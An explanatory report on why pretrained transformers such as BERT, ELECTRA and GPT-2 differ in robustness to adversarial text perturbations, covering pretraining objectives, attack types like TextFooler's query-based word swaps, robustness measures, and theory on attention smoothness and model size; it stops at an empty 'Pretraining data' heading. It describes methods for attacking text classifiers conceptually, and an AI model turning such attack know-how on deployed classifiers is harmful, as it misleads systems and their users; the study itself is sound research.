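# Why pretrained transformers differ in robustness to adversarial text perturbations: architecture, pretraining objective and model size

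## The models, the perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a text that is chosen to make a model err but should not change a human reader's answer. A text classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same under such changes. For example, a negative film review is still negative when "terrible" is misspelled or replaced with "dreadful", and a robust classifier still labels it negative.

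The classifiers in this report are pretrained transformers, a family of neural networks that Google's BERT made standard for text classification from 2018. Others in the family include RoBERTa from Facebook AI, XLNet from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, OpenAI's GPT-2, ELECTRA from Stanford and Google, Google's ALBERT and Microsoft's DeBERTa. When researchers train several of these models for the same task and then alter the test inputs, the models lose different amounts of accuracy. Explaining these differences is much harder than measuring them. The cause could be how information flows between words inside the network, the task used for pretraining, the model's size, its pretraining text, how it splits words into pieces, or the final training for the task at hand. Two released models usually differ in several of these respects at once, and each difference other than the one under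 study is a confound, meaning that it could also explain the result.

### From raw text to a classifier

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention rewrites each token's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" contains information about whether the sentence concerns a river or a loan.

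The attention pattern determines which positions can contribute to a token's vector. In a bidirectional model, each token can attend to the whole text, while in a left-to-right model it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for the second word of a sentence in a left-to-right model therefore cannot contain information from the tenth. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose the bidirectional pattern for *BERT* and contrasted it with OpenAI's first GPT model, which is left-to-right.

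Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns a prediction task from a large body of unlabelled text, and the correct answers come from the text itself. Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled data for one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

Devlin and colleagues turn BERT into a classifier by adding one small weight matrix. Every input begins with a special classification symbol, and the top layer's vector at that position, $C$, which has $H$ numbers, serves as a summary of the text. The new matrix $W$, with one row for each of the $K$ labels, converts $C$ into $K$ scores, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The loss on an example is $-\log(\text{softmax}(CW^{T}))$ at the correct label, and training adjusts every parameter in the network, including $W$, to reduce it. In the smaller BERT, $H$ is 768, so a two-label task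 adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for the standard tasks.

Because so much of the finished classifier comes from pretraining, it is a natural place to look for the cause of differences in robustness. Fine-tuning also adds variation. Devlin and colleagues found it sometimes unstable for the larger BERT on small datasets, so they ran several restarts and kept the best. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports the median of ten fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network, because accuracy on the smaller tasks can vary substantially with the random seed. A test that fine-tunes each model once cannot distinguish a small gap between models from this variation.

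### Four pretraining objectives

A pretraining objective is the prediction task a model is trained on in the first stage. Four objectives matter here, and the sentence "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin and colleagues, illustrates all of them. The text is a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $n = 4$ in this example, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token. Every loss below is a negative logarithm of a probability, so it is small when the network gives a high probability to the right answer.

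*Causal language modelling*, the objective of GPT-2, predicts each token from those before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

GPT-2 is trained to predict each word from the words before it, such as "dog" from "my", "is" from "my dog" and "hairy" from "my dog is". It learns from every position, but always without the words that come later. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the task would be trivial if the vector used to predict "hairy" could draw on "hairy" itself. Comparing GPT-2 with a bidirectional model therefore varies both the objective and the attention pattern.

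*Masked language modelling*, the objective of BERT and RoBERTa, hides some tokens and predicts them from the text on both sides. If $m$ is the set of hidden positions and $x^{\text{masked}}$ the text with the gaps in it, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t \in m} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x^{\text{masked}})$$

Suppose the fourth token in "my dog is hairy" is masked, so the network receives "my dog is [MASK]". If it gives "hairy" a probability of 0.05, the loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The other three tokens add nothing to the loss. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of tokens at random for prediction, so the other 85% don't contribute directly to the loss.

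Because the mask symbol never occurs in fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues reduce the mismatch by using it for only 80% of the chosen tokens. They leave another 10% unchanged and replace the last 10% with random words, so the input might read "my dog is apple" while the right answer is still "hairy". Random words thus occupy about 1.5% of all positions. This matters for robustness because it exposes BERT to corrupted text in pretraining, although the corruption is rare and mostly absurd, and BERT is not trained to identify which word is wrong.

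BERT also trains on a side task called next-sentence prediction, in which it decides whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text, as it does in half the examples. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, dropped this task after finding that accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly without it. They also choose new positions to mask each time the network sees a passage, whereas the original BERT code reused a small set of maskings.

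*Permutation language modelling*, the objective of XLNet, predicts tokens in a randomly drawn order $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \dots, x_{z_{t-1}})\right]$$

The words keep their positions in the sentence, and the order determines only which words the network may look at for each prediction. If the drawn order is "is", "my", "hairy", "dog", the network predicts "my" from "is", then "hairy" from "is" and "my", then "dog" from the other three words, two of which are to its right. Over many draws, the network predicts each word from many different sets of other words. Training hides words by blocking attention to them, so no mask symbol enters the text. In practice, XLNet predicts only about 15% of the tokens, as Clark and colleagues point out, so the training objective sums only over the tokens at the end of the order,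 which have the most context.

*Replaced-token detection*, the objective of ELECTRA, needs two networks. The generator is a small masked language model. It fills the hidden positions with words sampled from its own predictions, which gives a corrupted text $\tilde{x}$. The discriminator reads the corrupted text and estimates for every position the probability $D(\tilde{x}, t)$ that the token is the original one. Its loss is

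$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\tilde{x}_t = x_t] \log D(\tilde{x}, t) + \mathbb{1}[\tilde{x}_t \neq x_t] \log\big(1 - D(\tilde{x}, t)\big) \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the two networks' losses together over the whole body of text $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\min_{\theta_G, \theta_D} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(x, \theta_G) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(x, \theta_D)$$

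Clark and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 50, because a yes-or-no question produces a far smaller loss than a choice among 30,000 tokens.

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose the generator puts "friendly" in the fourth position. The discriminator reads "my dog is friendly", and the right answers are original, original, original, replaced. If it gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 of being original, its loss, summed over all four positions, is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9 - \ln 0.7 \approx 0.79$. The generator gave "hairy" a probability of 0.05, so its loss is 3.0, and the combined loss is $3.0 + 50 \times 0.79$, or about 42.5. If the generator had sampled "hairy", the right answer at that position would have been "original". In an example from *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA* (Clark and Luong, 2020), "ate" replaces "cooked",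 which makes some sense but fits the sentence less well. Such replacements resemble an attacker's synonym swaps more than typos.

The generator is discarded after pretraining, so "ELECTRA" in every robustness study means the fine-tuned discriminator. The generator learns to predict the hidden words correctly and receives no signal from the discriminator, so ELECTRA's pretraining is not a kind of adversarial training, even though one network replaces words and the other detects the replacements. Clark and colleagues also tried training the generator to fool the discriminator, but this gave worse results on downstream tasks. That generator recovered the hidden word 58% of the time, against 65% for the ordinary one, and its samples had little variety.

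Nor is replaced-token detection a single change from masked language modelling. It puts plausible words where BERT has mask symbols, it collects a loss at every position, and it asks a yes-or-no question instead of demanding the word. Clark and colleagues trained intermediate versions to pull these apart, and scored them on GLUE, a standard battery of language-understanding tasks:

- BERT, as they retrained it, scores 82.2.
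- BERT with generator samples in place of the mask symbols scores 82.4.
- ELECTRA with its loss restricted to the 15% of positions that the generator filled also scores 82.4.
- A model that reads generator samples and predicts the identity of every token in the text scores 84.3.
- The full ELECTRA scores 85.0.

Most of the gain comes from learning at every position. These scores are for unaltered text, and gains in robustness may not come from the same sources. A study that finds ELECTRA more robust than BERT has tested all the differences between them together. Researchers would need to test versions like these to find out which differences helped.

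### Which models differ in what

The table compares the main models. The entries for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA come from their developers' descriptions. XLNet's parameter counts and data and ALBERT's largest size come from Clark and colleagues, and GPT-2's tokenizer type comes from Liu and colleagues. The remaining entries are the commonly cited specifications of the released models. "BERT's corpora" are BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, and M and B stand for million and billion.

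| Model | Attention pattern | Objective | Parameters | Pretraining data | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Bidirectional | Masked, plus next-sentence prediction | Base 110M, Large 340M | BERT's corpora: 3.3B words, 16GB | WordPiece, 30K tokens |
| RoBERTa | Bidirectional | Masked | Base about 125M, Large 356M | BERT's corpora plus news, web pages and stories: over 160GB | Byte-level BPE, 50K |
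| XLNet | Follows a random order in pretraining | Permutation | Base 117M, Large 360M | Base as first published: BERT's corpora. Large: 33B tokens, with web text and newswire added | SentencePiece, 32K |
| GPT-2 | Left to right | Causal | About 124M to 1.5B | WebText: pages linked from Reddit, about 40GB | Byte-level BPE, 50K |
| ELECTRA | Bidirectional | Replaced-token detection | Small 14M, Base 110M, Large 335M | Small and Base as first published: BERT's corpora. Large: XLNet's 33B tokens | BERT's lower-case WordPiece, 30K |
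| ALBERT | Bidirectional, with one set of weights shared by all layers | Masked, plus sentence-order prediction | About 12M to 235M | BERT's corpora, with additions in some releases | SentencePiece, 30K |
| DeBERTa | Bidirectional, with separate vectors for content and position | Masked | Base about 140M, Large about 400M | About 80GB | Byte-level BPE, 50K |
| DeBERTaV3 | As DeBERTa | Replaced-token detection | Base about 180M, Large about 430M | About 160GB | SentencePiece, 128K |

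Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary of word fragments from statistics of the training text. WordPiece and SentencePiece tokenizers also produce fragments. Byte-level BPE starts from raw bytes, so it can encode any string without using an "unknown" token.

The cleanest comparison of objectives in the table is between BERT-Base and ELECTRA-Base, provided that both come from the runs described by Clark and colleagues, who retrained BERT-Base themselves. Both models have 110 million parameters and the same architecture, and both were trained with the same vocabulary, 3.3-billion-token corpus and amount of computation. Unlike the original BERT, neither was trained on next-sentence prediction. The remaining difference is slight. ELECTRA's generator uses part of its compute, so ELECTRA trained for 766,000 steps against BERT's million and saw about a quarter less text. On GLUE, ELECTRA scored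 85.1 and BERT scored 82.2.

However, the released "ELECTRA-Base" checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) is a different model, which Clark and colleagues call ELECTRA-Base++. They trained it on XLNet's 33 billion tokens for four million steps, using about five times the computation of the matched run. The Keras page for the *ElectraBackbone model* lists its base ELECTRA as trained on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, which would be wrong if Keras repackages the released checkpoint. The retrained BERT was not in the initial release either, so most robustness studies will have paired Google's original BERT-Base with ELECTRA-Base++. These two models match in size, vocabulary and attention pattern, but differ in objective, amount and kind of training text, length of training and use of next-sentence prediction. If ELECTRA does better in such a test, the extra data is as plausible an explanation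 as replaced-token detection until someone rules it out.

The released models differ even more in training at the large size, since ELECTRA-Large used XLNet's data and trained for 1.75 million steps with batches eight times as big as BERT's. But Clark and colleagues also trained their own BERT-Large with the same settings and training time as a shorter ELECTRA-Large run. That BERT-Large scored 87.2 and the ELECTRA-Large 89.0. Testing the robustness of these two models would be informative.

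BERT-Base and BERT-Large are a good pair for studying the effect of size because they share an objective, corpora and tokenizer. BERT-Large has 24 layers to BERT-Base's 12, with wider vectors and more attention heads. GPT-2's four sizes allow a similar comparison. Parameter count is a poor way to compare the sizes of models from different families. ALBERT's largest model has 235 million parameters, fewer than BERT-Large, because its layers reuse the same weights. Yet Clark and colleagues estimate that its pretraining took about 160 times as much computation as BERT-Large's. More than half of DeBERTaV3-Base's parameters are in its table of token vectors because its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

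Robustness studies most readily compare BERT with RoBERTa, but this comparison is poorly suited to isolating a cause. Although the two models share an architecture and core objective, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ten times as much text, used larger batches and longer sequences, replaced the tokenizer and removed next-sentence prediction. Their own checks on unaltered text suggest that some of these changes hardly matter there. Redrawing the masks changed accuracy on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) from 84.3 to 84.0, and the new tokenizer made only slight differences, some for the worse. Neither check involved altered inputs, and a tokenizer that makes little difference on clean text may still behave differently on misspelt words.

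XLNet-Base and BERT-Base make a better comparison than any that involves XLNet-Large. The version of XLNet-Base that Liu and colleagues cite was trained on BERT's corpora with the same batch size and number of steps, so the main differences are the objective and the tokenizer. As with ELECTRA, a study that relies on this match has to check that its checkpoint comes from that training run.

GPT-2 has no close match among these models. It shares a type of tokenizer with RoBERTa but differs from it in attention pattern, objective and data. The first GPT was closer to BERT. Devlin and colleagues deliberately made BERT-Base the same size as GPT and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking. But BERT was trained on about four times as many words, in batches four times as large. Comparing DeBERTa with DeBERTaV3 doesn't isolate the effect of replaced-token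 detection, because the data and the vocabulary also changed.

### Kinds of perturbation

Researchers classify perturbations by the unit of text they alter. Character-level perturbations change letters within a word. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, illustrate these with short factual questions. Inserting a letter gives "Who was the firsdt governor of Alaska?", and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard gives "Who is the Prime Monister of Canada?" Their other operations delete, repeat or swap letters, substitute a common misspelling ("florescent bulb"), or change the case, as in "How many hearts does an OCTOPUS have?"

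The same perturbation, such as a change of case, can test different things in different models. The released ELECTRA and the uncased version of BERT convert all text to lower case before processing it, so "OCTOPUS" and "octopus" are the same input to them. Their perfect stability under this change comes from that conversion rather than from anything they learned.

Word-level changes remove, repeat, reorder or replace whole words. Moradi and Samwald's program, which looks up synonyms in a dictionary, turns "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" into "What valued rock is a form of pure carbon?" The result is clumsy and might make a reader hesitate. This is a common problem with automatic synonyms, because a dictionary synonym can fit the sentence poorly. Some word-level changes also alter the meaning. The same study's negation test produces "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?",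 and a model may well need to change its answer. Such a test is useful, but it falls outside the definition of an adversarial perturbation. Moradi and Samwald say that someone has to check word-level changes against the task before using them.

Sentence-level changes rephrase a whole sentence or add new text. In an invented example, the review "The plot drags and the acting is wooden" gains the sentence "My brother and I saw it on a Tuesday." The review is still negative, so a model that changes its prediction to "positive" is responding to irrelevant text. In question answering, the added sentence can be a decoy that closely resembles the question but concerns another person or place.

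Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the requirement on such changes into symbols. For a classifier $F$ and an original text $X$, an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ counts as a valid adversarial example if

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\text{Sim}$ measures how similar the two texts are and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The second condition stands in for the human reader, and everything depends on how good a stand-in it is. Lower the threshold $\epsilon$, and more attacks succeed, some of them because the text no longer means what it did. An error on a text like that is no fault of the model's.

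### Random noise, fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A test can introduce the same typo at random or by deliberate choice. Moradi and Samwald randomly select which word to alter and how, which they present as a simulation of the imperfect text that a system meets in ordinary use rather than the worst case that an adversary looks for. Random noise mostly alters words that have little bearing on the answer, so a model can do well against it and still fail badly when someone chooses the word carefully.

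An adaptive attack queries or inspects the model under test while it searches for a damaging change. In TextFooler, an attack built by Jin and colleagues, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can submit texts and see the predictions and confidence scores. The attacker uses the scores to find the words that most affect that model's predictions.

A fixed perturbed test set is a set of altered inputs that researchers prepare once, without reference to the models being tested, and give to every model. Random noise can take this form if the experimenter saves the altered texts instead of drawing new ones for each model. The output of an adaptive attack on another model, called a surrogate, can also serve as a fixed set, which then measures how well perturbations that fool the surrogate also fool the tested models. If BERT is both the surrogate and one of the models compared,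 the set is not fixed with respect to BERT. Its inputs target BERT's own weaknesses, so the test is easier for the other models.

Fixed sets test every model on the same texts, so a difference in score cannot come from one model having been given harder ones. However, they tend to understate how badly each model could fail. Adaptive attacks come closer to the worst case, but they test each model on different texts. If the attack's search is less effective against one kind of model, that model will look more robust than it is. Studies using fixed sets and studies using adaptive attacks can therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

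### Three measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. Write $C$ for clean accuracy and $A$ for accuracy under attack. If the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong, as an attacker has every reason to, the success rate is

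$$S = \frac{C - A}{C}$$

Jin and colleagues report the two accuracies for BERT on several datasets, with 1,000 test examples from each. BERT fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics. The attack was almost equally effective on both, with success rates of 86.6% and 86.7%. The news classifier lost more points, 81.7 compared with 74.5, because it had more correct answers before the attack.

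The same thing can happen between two models on one dataset. In an invented example with 1,000 test inputs, Model P classifies 950 correctly before the attack and Model Q classifies 800 correctly. After the attack, each classifies 400 correctly, so the models are equally robust by accuracy under attack (40%). But the attack broke 550 of P's 950 correct answers (57.9%) and 400 of Q's 800 (50%), so Q is more robust by attack success rate. If P had kept 430 correct answers, the two measures would rank the models in opposite orders, because P would have both the higher accuracy under attack (43% against 40%) and the higher attack success rate (54.7% against 50%).

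The better measure depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to deploy cares how many inputs it will get right under attack, and should prefer P, which keeps 430. Someone who wants to know whether a pretraining objective makes correct predictions harder to overturn should look at the success rate, although it is probably slightly biased against P. The extra 150 inputs that P gets right and Q does not are probably difficult ones, on which P's margin is thin and its predictions are easy to overturn. The same problem arises with real models. BERT-Base and ELECTRA-Base differ by almost three points on clean GLUE even when data, size and computation match, so a study of that pair should report clean accuracy next to whichever robustness measure it uses.

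On fixed perturbed test sets, the formula for $S$ can understate the share of correct answers lost, because these sets include inputs that the model originally got wrong, and a perturbation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and typos make 15 of those answers wrong but correct 3 of the 10 errors. Accuracy drops to 78%, so the formula gives a rate of 13.3%, although the model lost 15 of its 90 correct answers, or 16.7%.

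Accuracy under attack also depends on how many words the attacker may change and how many queries it may make, so two models can be compared only if the attacker had the same limits against both. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed an average of 6.1% of the words in long film reviews to reduce BERT's accuracy to 13.6%, and 22.0% of the words in news items to reduce it to 12.5%. A stricter limit on changes would have left BERT with higher accuracy on the news items. On the long reviews, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per text against BERT and 524 against an older convolutional network, so a cap of 600 queries would have made BERT look more robust.

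## The competing explanations and what each predicts

A model's attention pattern, pretraining objective, size, pretraining data, tokenizer and fine-tuning could each affect how well it withstands altered text. Plausible explanations are easy to construct for any of these, and some features could plausibly either increase or reduce robustness. It therefore helps to spell out each explanation's steps from cause to effect and which result would count against it.

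### Attention pattern

In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to an altered token, so one typo can change every vector in the text within a single layer. In a causal decoder such as GPT-2, it can change only the vectors at its own position and later ones. If an attacker alters the third token of a ten-token text, the change can reach all ten positions in BERT and eight in GPT-2. If the attacker alters the ninth, it can still reach all ten in BERT but only two in GPT-2. Limiting how far an alteration spreads might make causal decoders more robust, but these counts alone don't show that it does.

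But with GPT-2, the classifier usually reads only the last of the ten vectors, which is the only one that can draw on the whole text. A change anywhere in the text can affect that vector, so the causal mask reduces the number of paths from the change to the classifier's answer but doesn't block them all.

GPT-2's causal mask may even be a disadvantage. The model builds the vector for a misspelt word without using the words after it, which may be the ones that show what the writer meant, although later positions can partly make up for this. The classifier also reads GPT-2's last token, which is part of the text unless the developer appends a special end symbol. An attacker who alters that token changes how the classifying position weighs everything else, whereas BERT's classification symbol cannot be edited.

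If the attention pattern affects robustness, the gap between BERT and GPT-2 should vary with the altered word's position, even when the words compared are equally important to the answer. A gap that is the same at every position would count against this explanation. The cleanest test would be to pretrain one architecture twice on the same data, with and without the causal attention mask, using an objective that works for both.

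How strongly a change affects each position may matter more than how many positions it can reach. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared self-attention with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary along. Their analysis covers one attention layer with a single head. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

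$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j$$

and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. If an attacker changes the vector at position $m$ by $\Delta x$, only one score changes for each other position $i$, namely $s_{im}$. It changes by the inner product of $x_i$ with the fixed vector $W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta x$. Suppose that the word vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and that $\Delta x$ has length at most $\delta$. Then

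$$\mathbb{E}\,|s'_{im} - s_{im}| \leq \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C = \lVert W^Q \rVert\, \lVert W^K \rVert$$

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so changing one word of a transformer's input has little effect at most positions. With $d = 768$, the divisor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 28. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, each vector feeds into the next, so changing one word changes its own vector and all later ones.

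The theorem covers only the attention scores in a single layer, but an altered word also changes the content of every mixture that includes it. Hsieh and colleagues observed that changing one word in BERT's input affected few positions after the first layer, but the effect spread to the whole text in later layers. Attacks still moved BERT's vectors less than a recurrent network's, by 0.56 of their length on average compared with 0.83.

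Their attacks on 100 restaurant and business reviews support the same conclusion. An attack that replaced one influential word while keeping the sentence's overall vector similar succeeded 78% of the time against the recurrent network and 50% against BERT. A three-layer BERT without pretraining did about as well as the pretrained one, at 53%. When replacements came from a synonym list, the rates were 27% for the recurrent network, 6% for BERT and 15% for the BERT without pretraining, so pretraining or depth seems to have helped there. However, many of the altered reviews were poor. Human raters agreed with the original label on only 68.8% of those made against BERT and on 52.1%, close to chance, of those made against the recurrent network. In any case, BERT, ELECTRA and GPT-2 all use self-attention, so an advantage over recurrent networks can't explain the differences between them.

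### How far attention can amplify a change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can move per unit of movement in its input:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

With a constant of 3, for example, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For instance, suppose three tokens have the one-number vectors $0$, $-t$ and $t$, and all the weights are 1. The first token attends equally to all three, and its output changes with its input at the rate $2t^2/3 + 1/3$, which is 1 when $t = 1$ and 67 when $t = 10$. The further apart the other two tokens are, the faster a small change to the first token shifts its attention from one to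 the other.

Real transformers avoid this extreme because normalisation keeps each token vector within some radius $R$, and on bounded inputs attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded it for a single head, with and without the causal mask. For $n$ tokens, with $V$ the value matrix and $A$ the scaled product of the query and key matrices, the bounds are

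$$\text{Lip}_{\text{unmasked}} \leq \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

$$\text{Lip}_{\text{masked}} \leq \sqrt{3}\,\lVert V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}$$

The masked and unmasked upper bounds both grow with $\sqrt{n}$. At 100 tokens the masked bound can be about half the unmasked one, but a smaller upper bound does not mean that the actual constant is smaller. Castin and colleagues also measured the local constant (how much the model amplifies tiny changes to a given input) in BERT, run both as an ordinary encoder and with a causal mask. On real text of up to 100 tokens, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ in both cases. On artificial inputs designed to be difficult, it grew as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$. They tentatively attribute this to a link between the length of the text and the size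 of its normalised vectors, which is a property of that trained model rather than of masking in general. So the mathematics gives little reason to expect the mask alone to make a large difference.

Their measurements also bear on the earlier theorem about attention scores, which gives a useful bound only if $C$ is moderate. With token vectors rescaled to length 1, their figures for pretrained BERT and GPT-2 imply a $C$ of at least about 100. Swapping one random unit vector for another gives $\delta \approx 1.4$, so with $d = 768$ the theorem allows an average score change of about 5. That is enough to multiply an attention weight by roughly 150 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, so the theorem guarantees very little when a word is swapped.

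The difficulty is more general, because an attacker who edits text cannot make small changes to the word vectors. BERT takes these vectors from a table with 30,000 rows, and a synonym swap replaces one row with another. A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of a swap to the constant times the distance between the two vectors, but constants multiply from layer to layer. If each of twelve layers could at most double a change, the limit for the whole stack would be a factor of 4,096, which is far too loose to guarantee that a prediction stays the same.

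The bounds can also be too pessimistic, because they cover movement in the worst possible direction and there may be no word in that direction. A model with a large Lipschitz constant might keep its answer under all fifty synonyms available to an attacker, while a model with a smaller constant changes its answer under one of them. Ranking two models by Lipschitz constant can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by robustness to word swaps. Typos fit the framework even less well, because they often change the number of tokens and the formula doesn't define a distance between sequences of different lengths.

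### Pretraining objective

Most arguments about the pretraining objective concern ELECTRA. Its discriminator is pretrained on texts in which another network has replaced some words with plausible alternatives, much as a synonym attack does. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tentatively suggest in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* that this pretraining might help the model keep its prediction when an attacker swaps a word.

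ELECTRA's pretraining input does contain wrong words, but fewer than the 15% of positions that the generator fills. Clark and colleagues found that the generator's best guess is the original word about 65% of the time, so perhaps 5% of all positions hold a wrong word, or somewhat more because the generator samples from its predictions. BERT's random words fill 1.5% of positions.

A strong objection to this explanation is that ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words, whereas a robust classifier has to give the same output despite the replacements. If the generator replaces "terrible" with "dreadful" in "The plot is terrible", the discriminator should label the fourth word "replaced" instead of "original", but a sentiment classifier should still output "negative". Pretraining thus penalises ELECTRA for treating two near-synonyms as interchangeable, although doing so would protect it from a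 synonym attack.

The discriminator computes the probability that a word is original by multiplying the top-layer vector $h_t$ by a weight vector $w$ and applying the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To lower this probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the product $w^\top h_t$ has to fall from 2.2 to −2.2, so $h_t$ must change by at least $4.4 / \lVert w \rVert$. Replaced-token detection trains the network to make changes of this size in response to a single word.

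This doesn't prove that ELECTRA is fragile. Fine-tuning discards $w$ and trains new weights, which are applied to the vector at the classification symbol. If a replacement shifts that vector only at right angles to the direction that separates positive from negative reviews, the sentiment score does not change. A network that can recognise a suspicious word could even learn to discount it, but ordinary fine-tuning data contains no planted replacements, so the training loss does not reward discounting them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the ability to detect replacements makes ELECTRA more robust, less robust or neither.

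Masked language modelling is in one respect closer to what robustness requires, because BERT must predict the original word even where its input contains a random one. Two of the intermediate models that Clark and colleagues trained would make a good test of this, because they have equal GLUE scores and both learn only from the positions that the generator filled. One restores the original words, and the other only detects the replacements. If practice with corrupted text is what helps, they should be about equally robust. If detection adds something, the detecting model should be more robust, and if the objection is right, it should be less robust.

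A simpler check is to compare types of perturbation. ELECTRA's generator produces plausible words and fragments, rarely misspellings, so training on its samples should help more against synonym swaps than against typos. If ELECTRA's lead over BERT is just as large on typos, something else is probably responsible.

Permutation language modelling trains XLNet to predict words from many different subsets of the context, so it might depend less on any single word. That would help when words are missing, but XLNet has no obvious advantage against substitutions, because its pretraining does not include wrong words.

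### Model size

The argument for size is that a network needs spare parameters to fit its training data smoothly. A small network can fit the data only with a function that changes abruptly between examples, and an attacker can exploit the abrupt changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of this. Let $n$ now be the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the inputs and $p$ the number of parameters. With high probability, every function in the class that fits the labels to an error of at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, satisfies

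$$\text{Lip}(f) \geq \widetilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

The symbol $\widetilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise.
- A small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs.

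The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Isoperimetry makes this function nearly constant, so the probability that it fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a decent chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives $L \geq \sqrt{nd/p}$.

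This lower limit falls by a factor of $\sqrt{340/110} \approx 1.76$ from BERT-Base (110 million parameters) to BERT-Large (340 million). Its absolute level depends on what counts as the dimension of a text. For 10,000 training examples of 128 tokens, with each token a vector of 768 numbers, the limit is about 3.0 for BERT-Base and 1.7 for BERT-Large, leaving out $\epsilon/\sigma$ and the hidden factors. If the texts vary along only about 100 dimensions, the limit is below 0.1 for both models and hardly constrains either.

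The theorem makes size necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient, so a large network can still be as abrupt as a small one. The limit also applies only to a model that fits its training data more closely than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid it, and fine-tuning for only a few passes may well have the same effect. They call their application of the theorem to real images "highly speculative". It's also unclear whether text satisfies isoperimetry, since each word vector comes from a finite table and neighbouring words depend on each other. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extend the theory to other settings, but it still concerns Lipschitz constants, which don't directly measure robustness to word swaps.

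Greater size could also reduce robustness, because a larger network can pick up subtler cues that an attacker can remove without a reader noticing. If size instead improves robustness, the attack success rate should fall from BERT-Base to BERT-Large and across the four sizes of GPT-2. A flat or rising rate would be evidence against this improvement. Accuracy under attack is the wrong measure for this test because larger models usually start with higher clean accuracy.

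### Pretraining data

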